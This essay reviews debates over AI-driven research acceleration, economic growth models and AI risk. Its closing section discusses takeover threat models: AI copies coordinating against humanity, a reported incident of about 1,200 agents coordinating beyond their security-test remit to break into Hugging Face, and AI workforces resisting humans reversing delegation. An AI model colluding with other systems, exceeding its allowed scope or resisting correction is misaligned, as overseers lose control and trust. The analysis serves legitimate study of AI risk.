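AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a runaway process. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff while the pace METR measured doubled. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress would keep speeding up even if Anthropic stopped adding them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

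Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, so each doubling of efficiency has to make research twice as productive to keep up. A gain of 15% per point compounds to a doubling over five points. The threshold therefore roughly corresponds to a model gaining five points each time efficiency doubles.

They estimate that the actual return is about 9% per point. This is based on a report that engineers' productivity rose fourfold while the best models improved by 16 points, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, a five-point improvement makes research only about 1.5 times as productive. If ideas have become twice as hard to find in the meantime, the next doubling takes longer than the last. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

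METR's newer result can't be used directly in this calculation because it measures the pace of overall progress, not the productivity of research. Cotra's tenfold speed-up is closer to the right measure. The fourfold figure matches what Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, seven months before the end of the period METR assessed. On Anthropic's version of the index, dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so those months would add about 17 points to the original 16. A tenfold gain over 33 points is a return of 7% a point. At the older pace of about 15 points a year, the total would be 25 points and the return 10% a point. The two versions of the index may not have identical units, but both returns are well below 15%.

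Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a true fourfold gain, the company would be just as happy to have no AI and staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. The essay judges a gain that large very unlikely. If the real gain was only twofold in March and tenfold in October, research became five times as productive in seven months. That is a gain of 10% to 20% per point, depending on which pace we use, and the upper end is above the threshold. A lower figure for March therefore makes the current loop look stronger.

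The loop isn't self-sustaining yet, according to the central figures. But Cunningham and colleagues stress the "vast uncertainty" in their data and model, see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

A single estimate of the return to ability combines two kinds of improvement. An AI can come to need less computing power, so that the same chips run more copies of it, or it can learn to do work that only people could do before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the two separately and finds that an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips requires both.

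The usual growth equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough first-year computer science students could outdo a researcher like Alec Radford. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which have to get done. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain. If AI labour were free and unlimited, research could grow to at most

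(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its original level, where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. The table gives this ceiling for strictly necessary tasks (σ = 0) and for the value in Tadepalli's calibration (σ = 0.61):

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

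Cheaper AI can't raise these limits. If only half the tasks are automated, even a company with a billion AI researchers has to wait for people to do the other half. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% matters far more than any reduction in AI's cost.

But the company can approach the ceiling only if it has enough AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 500 more. Even if AI learns every task, the company has the labour of only 1,500 researchers. To go further, it needs AI that does the same work with less computing power.

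Efficiency and capability improvements each have their own return to research effort, r. For efficiency, r is the number of times the AI labour supply doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles. Both values must be above 1 for an explosion, and the lower one determines how the process ends.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, from existing studies of algorithmic progress. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled every four to seven months. From this and an assumption about how task lengths are distributed, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

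An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, including 85% of those where efficiency progress is in the fastest fifth of its range and none of those where it is in the slowest fifth. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. In this model, the number of AI researchers the chips can run is therefore a more likely obstacle than their ability, which counts against the claim that intelligence is the binding constraint.

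The model may overstate capability returns. METR's time horizon is measured on software and research tasks with clear goals, and the part of AI research that only humans do may consist mostly of messier tasks. If AI learns those more slowly, capability returns are lower than 3.45. The model also leaves out experimental and training compute, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottlenecks that worry Erdil and Besiroglu most.

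Tadepalli's result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself today. Tadepalli calculates where the loop is heading if past trends continue, and it can strengthen as AI takes over more tasks.

### A narrow acceleration

Tadepalli's model covers only AI research tasks, and an AI could take over all of them without being much good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. They distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so the loop could speed up while broad abilities lagged.

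Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 25% less time than the last, but adds less and less to AI's ability at other work:

| Doubling | Time it takes | Gain in broad ability | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 5 points | 5.0 |
| Second | 9 months | 4 points | 5.3 |
| Third | 6.8 months | 3 points | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 2 points | 4.7 |

Inside the company, research has become more than twice as fast, but customers who use the AI for other work see hardly any change in how quickly it improves. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while other practical skills may require data that the company doesn't have.

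In practice the division wouldn't be so sharp, because much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check. Progress would probably spread to those fields first and affect the economy very unevenly. We can't tell from METR's figures whether this is already happening, since they cover only well-specified tasks. An acceleration of this kind would satisfy the premises about AI research, but the resulting AI could still be far from the kind doomers fear, which is better than people at nearly everything.

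### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel expects the acceleration to broaden. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

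Patel cites METR's assessment, the 26% estimate, and OpenAI's report that the heaviest AI users among its researchers increased their daily spending on coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during one summer. The spending shows enthusiasm more than results. Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

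Toby Ord has objected that AI is good at proofs but has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Mathematicians want understanding as well as settled conjectures, while AI companies mostly want methods that work and don't much mind if nobody knows why.

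Patel also thinks many advances in AI came from combining existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues, for example, that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because other researchers had already worked out the value of attention, its central mechanism. Persistent AI systems that know all the neighbouring fields should be good at finding such combinations.

This is a good reason to expect AI to contribute a lot, but checking an idea takes far more computation in AI research than in mathematics. A program can check a formal proof from the proof alone, but testing a design whose advantage appears only at scale requires a large training run. Douglas's example also shows only that the ideas behind the transformer were available. Researchers would still have had to pick the right combination from all those that looked promising in 2015.

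On 24 November Patel answered critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader used AI at work every day but had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed, saying that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can't edit Patel's videos. On this view, slow progress in most offices is weak evidence about AI research, where results are easier to check. The view is consistent, but it makes Patel's prediction depend entirely on gains in AI research spreading to other work.

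Patel expects them to spread because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. The techniques behind reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programming. GPT-6 is still narrow by Patel's standards, yet it is much better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. Patel expects automated research to produce an improvement of that size in one year.

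Narrow research has repeatedly produced broad improvements, which supports Patel's view. But companies were also adding enormous amounts of compute and data from many fields at the same time, so nobody has yet seen how far the gains spread when only the algorithms improve.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining what to measure. An AI can improve any score, including one that no longer reflects what its designers wanted, and turning a vague goal into a reliable test takes data and effort. Patel answered with several tests that don't depend on any particular method. The most basic measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

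Predicting unseen text answers Wu's objection for the main phase of training, and researchers have used it as a guide for years. It doesn't measure whether a company's model will give sound advice or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing. The video game test comes closer to measuring general learning, but an AI that practised on thousands of games might do well on the next one without being able to learn anything else quickly. Wu's objection is therefore weakest for AI research itself and much stronger for the step from AI research to every other field.

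Wu also complained that Patel assumed AI would simply automate the production of data. Patel replied that in the study of training text done with Han, most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers did this work without being experts in the subjects the text was about, so an AI that can replace them could do it too. The study covers only the first phase of training, and in later phases companies still rely on demonstrations by paid experts. Patel's evidence doesn't show how soon they could stop.

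## Would far more intelligence transform the economy?

The argument's fifth premise is that great intelligence brings great power over the world, and one way to gain such power is to produce far more than anyone else can. Many economists doubt that intelligence alone would achieve this soon, because most production depends on much besides intelligence. Even if Patel is right and AI becomes better than people at every job that requires only a computer, somebody still has to grow food, pour concrete and run clinical trials.

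### One slow task can hold back the rest

A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and holds back the whole, however much the other tasks improve. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in 1993, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and no improvement to the rest of the shuttle would have made up for that.

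Aghion, Jones and Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They started from the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy. Slower sectors, including many services, come to make up a larger share and have more influence on overall growth. Growth may therefore depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

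Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the earlier formula for chips and researchers, without the weights, to all the tasks in an economy. With three tasks and a σ of 0.5, total output is

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃)

If each of three tasks produces 3 units, total output is 1. If two of the tasks become infinitely productive, total output rises only to 3, because the third task still produces only 3.

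Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, works out a case with real numbers. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, the formula multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). The software example corresponds to a σ of 0.5:

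| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

Jones also gives an illustrative figure for AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Output would rise by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. In the table, that gain requires a σ of 0.2. With the 0.5 that fits the software example, output would double, and with 0.8 it would rise 16-fold. So economists who agree on how much work AI will take over could still disagree enormously about its effect on the economy.

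The history of computing is evidence that σ is low. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but no one's productivity has risen by that factor. Jones (2025) reports in *AI and Economic Growth* that the share of GDP paid for computers fell from 3% to 2% over the past 25 years, because their prices fell faster than their quantity rose. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their budgets on it.

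But this evidence comes from machines that did a limited set of tasks. As Jones points out, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to choose the matrix. A faster computer only speeds up a step that was already fast, while an AI that could also choose the matrix would remove a weak link.

### An explosion that waits for the last task

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much growth has come from removing weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. (Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital.) Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held back overall productivity.

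Machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the gap at three percentage points a year or more. At three points, a machine that equals a worker when it takes over a task will be about twice as productive as a worker 24 years later. To find out which tasks businesses had automated, they used ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement", and they warn that their numbers are preliminary.

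They then simulate the future with a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts improving the way the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. This is singular growth, so the date isn't a forecast, just as the earlier ones weren't. But growth can still explode in a model built around weak links once machines have taken over the last human task.

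Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the faster simulation underestimates growth. In that simulation, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, a rate that would double the economy about every six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, which would double it in under three years, because automation will come earlier and robots will replace the human weak links. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks.

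Jones is less sceptical than the software example suggests. He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about how long the last weak links will survive. His model can't predict this, because anyone using it has to assume how quickly machines will improve at the tasks people still do.

He also warns that weak links could delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms. A factory needs every link to work, so an attacker has to break only one, perhaps by using a superhuman programmer to hack the financial system. Slow economic growth would therefore be poor evidence that AI was harmless.

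### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu instead divide the economy into work that could be done remotely and work that requires a body or a physical presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, though they also take a lot of thought. The remote part could still be very large, since 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic.

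In their model, each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and workers can move freely between sectors. AI easily replaces workers in the intelligence sector, but machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector. The economy combines the outputs of the two sectors.

Kording's *Intelligence saturation* explains the result with baseball. A smarter brain would predict the ball's path better, but the player's arm could still move only so fast. Similarly, if the two sectors are complements, more AI makes better use of the available factories, vehicles and workers until little is left to improve. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, unlimited intelligence could at most double output. If physical capacity then grew by 3% a year, so would the whole economy, however fast AI was improving.

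AI has two opposing effects on wages. It makes physical work more valuable, much as better lesson plans make a teacher more effective. It also pushes people out of remote jobs and into physical ones, which leaves less equipment for each worker. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, which holds the stock of AI capital fixed, the first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later, so wages rise and then fall.

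This pattern depends on the assumptions. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and eventually level off. If it doubles every two years and the outputs of the two sectors can easily replace each other, wages rise, fall, and then grow without limit once AI has taken over all the remote work. In every version, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in remote jobs falls. Statisticians could track that share now, though a fall in it wouldn't prove that wages were about to drop.

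Economists and computer scientists disagree mainly about how easily intelligence can substitute for physical production. A video call can replace a business flight, but no amount of software can replace a roof. Kording and Marinescu suggest that economists can justify expecting mild effects by treating intelligence and physical production as complements, while AI experts can justify expecting a singularity by treating them as substitutes.

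They borrow their baseline value from studies of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing. Nobody knows whether that number applies here, which is also the weakness of using manufacturing data to estimate the role of compute in AI research. Kording says economists could and should measure the right parameter.

A reader of Kording's essay raised a stronger objection: robots may be clumsy mainly because their control software is poor. In that case better AI would also improve the physical sector, and output could keep growing even if intelligence and physical production were strict complements. Robots would still need motors, metal and factories, but other robots could help make these. How long intelligence stays saturated therefore depends a lot on robotics.

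Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. Kording and Marinescu cite research finding that people with higher IQs aren't proportionately more successful. But differences in intelligence among people are small compared with the gap the doomer argument is about. Career success also depends partly on competing for a limited number of good jobs, so we can't infer from it how much a million extra engineers would add to the economy.

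### Why capable AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy. Researchers first have to invent a method, companies have to turn it into useful products, and customers have to adopt those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention does little to speed up the last one.

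Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years to pay off. Owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines and trained people to work in new ways. Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed that calling AI "normal" doesn't mean calling it trivial, since electricity was also a normal technology in their sense.

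Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital could install a new diagnostic system in an afternoon, but its doctors would want evidence that it worked on their patients, and somebody would have to decide who was responsible for its mistakes. Self-driving cars are one example. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 contest for them.

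The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay for office work, because companies already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. An AI that could do a whole job might also fit into a company much as a new remote employee does. But a company that adds AI to its old procedures could still be like the factory owner with the new motor, and someone would have to work out better procedures.

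A similar list of obstacles comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asked about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more intelligence would add when everything else stays the same. He named five things that could limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time.
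- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need for people's consent rule out many technically possible projects.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

So the head of a leading AI company, who expects enormous changes, doesn't think intelligence is the only constraint. But he thinks several of these limits would loosen over time. For example, an AI might design a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on animals, or find a better way to organise clinical trials. He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

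That would be a roughly tenfold acceleration, with the limits already taken into account. Amodei offered the figure as an informed guess, and he runs a company that benefits when people believe it. Even if he is right, much of the change might not show up in GDP. Conversable Economist expects only modest growth for a decade or two, but suggests that better health could matter more than AI's effect on the economy.

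### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. That means about 20% a year, enough to fit some 90 years of ordinary growth into ten. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

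Besiroglu started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and machines should double output even without new ideas. But a larger population also has more ideas, which everyone can use, so output more than doubles. In the past, a richer economy supported a larger population, so growth accelerated. Modern growth has stayed near 2% because human populations can't grow very fast. If AI can replace people, companies can expand the workforce as quickly as they can build chips.

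Clancy replied with a simple model based on the work of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose an invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, inventions take half as long. Suppose instead that machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, but each task also becomes 1% harder. The two effects cancel, and growth stays at 2%. This fits the 20th century, when businesses automated a lot of work but growth didn't speed up. For growth to become explosive, automation would have to become much faster or cover every task.

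Besiroglu answered that partial automation could be enough. He thought AI could raise output 10 to 100 times even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. Under the formula that Tadepalli used for human-only tasks in AI research, unlimited AI labour doing 75% of the tasks could raise output at most fourfold if every task is strictly necessary, and at most 16-fold if σ is 0.5. A decade of 20% annual growth requires about a sixfold rise, so Besiroglu's claim holds at a σ of 0.5 but fails if tasks can hardly replace one another.

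The rise would also have to happen quickly. A 16-fold increase spread over a century is growth of only 2.8% a year. Besiroglu expected automation to go from 20% to 90% of tasks within a few decades, because the computing power used to train AI had been doubling every six months. Clancy pointed out that this increase had not yet made the economy grow faster.

Clancy's own forecast relied on what he called "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need a season to grow, new drugs need trials, and many professions need licences. Some jobs leave no data for an AI to learn from. Audiences pay to see human performers even though they could listen to better recordings at home. Other work, such as advertising against a rival, could absorb any amount of intelligence without making society richer. He didn't think any one of these would stop explosive growth, but he expected them to add up.

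Besiroglu replied that a rich society could get around many of the delays. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of testing them one at a time, and simulations could replace some experiments. The potential profits would also put enormous pressure on governments to relax their rules. Clancy rightly found these answers speculative, but nobody has estimated how much each item on his long list would slow things down either.

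He ended by saying that he distrusts economic models far outside historical experience, and that the same distrust of "pure reason" makes him sceptical about how much a reasoning machine could achieve. This doubt applies to the whole doomer argument. An AI that thought much better than us would have a very powerful tool if thinking alone could reliably predict a transformed world. Otherwise, it will have to experiment and wait for results, as we do.

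Besiroglu later expressed scepticism about a software-only explosion. This is compatible with his 2023 argument, which was about a whole economy in which chips, robots and factories multiply along with the software.

### When growth pays for more research

A growing economy can also buy more of the inputs whose scarcity holds back AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as when better AI helps to design better chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. They find that automating research can set off both loops, which together can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

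Cunningham and colleagues build on this work with a simple way to combine the loops. They calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying its steps, where each step is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the previous one. Growth accelerates when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.8% on a fixed stock of chips. Because the speedup is less than 1%, progress fizzles out. But if the same improvement also raises a company's revenue enough to buy 0.5% more chips, and 1% more chips speeds up research by 0.6%, the extra chips add another 0.3%. The total speedup is then 1.1%, so progress accelerates.

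This matters for r, which fell to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 when Ho and Whitfill allowed for a fixed stock of chips. With the economic loop added to the same equation, the high estimate returns to the threshold if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency pays for 14% more chips, and the low estimate does if it pays for 41% more. Those increases don't seem large for an industry whose customers keep buying more AI as it improves.

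If efficiency doubled every two weeks, no chip factory could keep up, however much money the company had. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. It gives 65% to a loop in which AI improves chip technology and 80% to one in which AI helps produce more chips. The two loops with higher odds need manufacturing and construction, which take much longer than changing a program.

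Weak links also reduce the money available. If automating all cognitive labour raised output by only 19%, the economy would have relatively little extra to reinvest. AI companies can grow much faster than the economy for a while by taking business from others, but eventually they would become too large for that, and the economic loop would then depend on AI making the whole economy richer.

The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has modelled where this process could end. In his model, as computing power keeps expanding, the economy automates all the work that would otherwise become a bottleneck, though people may keep some supplementary work. Output then grows with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages stay above zero because they settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

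Restrepo's result and the saturation that Kording and Marinescu describe can both be correct, at different times. The gains from more intelligence level off while people and slow-growing machines still do essential physical work. If AI takes over that work too, the limit on output rises with the supply of chips. We can't tell from either model whether the first period will last five years or fifty.

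### A productivity rise without a clear cause

American productivity growth has recently increased from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Syverson (2026) calculates that if this lasted for a decade, GDP per person would be 7% higher than it otherwise would have been. That gain would be substantial but not unprecedented, since productivity grew by nearly 3% a year during the boom of 1995 to 2004. Other factors may have started the acceleration, but Syverson thinks AI could be contributing now and becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts.

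The increase is large compared with the more cautious forecasts. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032 and leave GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of less than 0.1 points a year over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7.

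The recent increase is 0.7 points too, but Syverson's figures are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, while the forecasts are for total factor productivity. Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused. If AI caused a third of it, its contribution would already be about as large as the peak Penn Wharton expected in 2032, but if it caused none, the cautious forecasts could still be right.

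The people closest to AI don't expect an imminent economic explosion either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, including employees of AI companies, and found that the median respondent in each expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. All five groups also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so they evidently think AI can advance substantially while growth stays fairly ordinary for a while.

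In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, while national productivity growth stayed below that of the internet boom. Jones would expect this, because most weak links are still in place. It is also consistent with Besiroglu's forecast, which was for AI that can do most human work, something current systems can't do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds that earlier technological revolutions took years or decades to appear in economic data, because businesses had to adapt first.

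GDP could also miss very fast growth inside the AI industry. In a paper described by the newsletter Import AI, economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada find that the American "AI economy" is growing by about 2,000% a year and that conventional statistics largely miss it. Clancy predicted something like this in 2023. He thought some sectors might see explosive progress, but that their products would become so cheap that they no longer made up much of GDP.

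More informative evidence will come when AI can do most office work reliably. If growth then stayed near 2.5% for another decade, Besiroglu's view that partial automation is enough would be hard to defend. If growth passed 13% before 2040, the economy would be ahead of even Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. A rise from 1.5% to 2.2% is compatible with either outcome.

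## Does the danger depend on unlimited self-improvement?

An AI could be dangerous long before it became godlike or showed up in the productivity figures. A reader of the sceptic's LessWrong post replied that AI doesn't have to improve itself infinitely to outmanoeuvre people. An AI as smart as the smartest human might be enough if it worked faster, copied itself after learning each new skill, and coordinated billions of copies better than we coordinate ourselves. The sceptic answered that the post was only about an intelligence explosion and made no claim about extinction.

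That is a fair answer, but then refuting endless self-improvement doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. The leading proponents also don't rely on endless improvement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence only as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities".

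Some pessimists also link the danger to enormous intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, breaks their statements into chains of reasoning. The most common pessimistic chain, which 12 speakers used, starts with AI becoming "vastly more capable" while pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Four speakers argued that people couldn't control or negotiate with something far more intelligent than themselves. "Vastly more capable" means well beyond expert level, though not unlimited, so we should check whether the case for danger works without assuming that much capability.

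### Hundreds of millions of ordinary experts

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to make that case without superintelligence. He supposes that an AI can do roughly what a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculates that the developer could reuse the computing power that trained the model to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent chips to run more copies.

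This estimate looks high for today's models, which use a lot of compute to reason while they work. Chan and colleagues' rough figure for OpenAI's chips was 20 million expert researchers, still about ten times the size of the US armed forces. If running a model became three times as efficient every year, the same chips could run about 300 million in two and a half years. So the argument from numbers requires only expert-level AI that runs on reasonably little compute, not an intelligence explosion.

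Speed would add to the advantage. An AI that worked 30 times as fast as a person would do about seven months of human work between a committee's weekly meetings.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that we would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who arrived within about a year, or that they would be much use outside fields that can absorb a lot of knowledge workers. This is a good objection to the idea that they would quickly transform the economy. It is less reassuring about a takeover, because AI systems working against us wouldn't need human managers. The response also finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doesn't think it depends on such large numbers.

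Karnofsky also considers whether AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would keep each other in check. He thinks this wouldn't help if the systems had goals that conflicted with ours and were willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of each side. But those conditions are far from certain. Among a million human employees, each with their own interests, somebody would probably give away a conspiracy. Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, argues that AI would be different. If a handful of companies each run a million copies of their best few models, he says, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything".

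There is some evidence that copies can cooperate without anyone telling them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But the agents were all working on the same kind of test, so we can't infer that copies doing thousands of different jobs would unite against humanity.

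### Why the cleverest people don't rule

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments like Karnofsky's move too quickly from capability to power. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises both utopian and dystopian writers for treating AI like a separate species. It distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change the world. Human power comes more from tools than from raw intelligence. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but they couldn't have moved a mountain or destroyed a city.

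*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. If a bank requires a human signature on large payments, for example, a better accounting program still can't make them alone. An AI therefore can't become powerful just by redesigning itself. Narayanan still held the paper's view in October 2026, after that year's advances in AI, when he was a guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

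Dwarkesh Patel (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When asked what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, but he admits that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and physicists don't run the world. Rulers are powerful because huge numbers of people accept their authority and work with them. Patel adds that companies are making AI smarter by training it on tasks like coding, which has little to do with gaining that kind of power.

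This exposes an ambiguity in the fifth premise, that great intelligence brings great power. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world, which makes the premise almost true by definition. But an AI that writes better code or proves harder theorems isn't necessarily becoming more intelligent in that sense.

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to a popular comparison for the same reason. In a 2015 radio interview, Nick Bostrom said that our intelligence gives us power over other animals, so the fate of gorillas depends on what we do. He said that more intelligent machines could have similar power over us. Brock replies that the comparison only illustrates helplessness, and that somebody still has to explain what the machine could do and how this would give it power over people who might resist.

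These criticisms work better against the image of a lone genius that outthinks everyone than against a large workforce. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel points out that Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, but that a country's average IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. The British example is more convincing than the national correlation, which is weak evidence about causes because rich countries can afford the schooling and healthcare that raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, without any single AI outwitting the world.

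A workforce like that could gain power because people gave it work. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano described a scenario in which people delegate their work to 100 billion AI "employees". None has to be a genius, but together they are much more powerful than the humans who hired them. If the humans later wanted to reverse the change, they would find that almost everyone doing anything in the world was an AI that didn't want them to. This answers at least part of Brock's question, since the AI systems would get their power from the same sources people do, namely jobs, money and other people's dependence on them.

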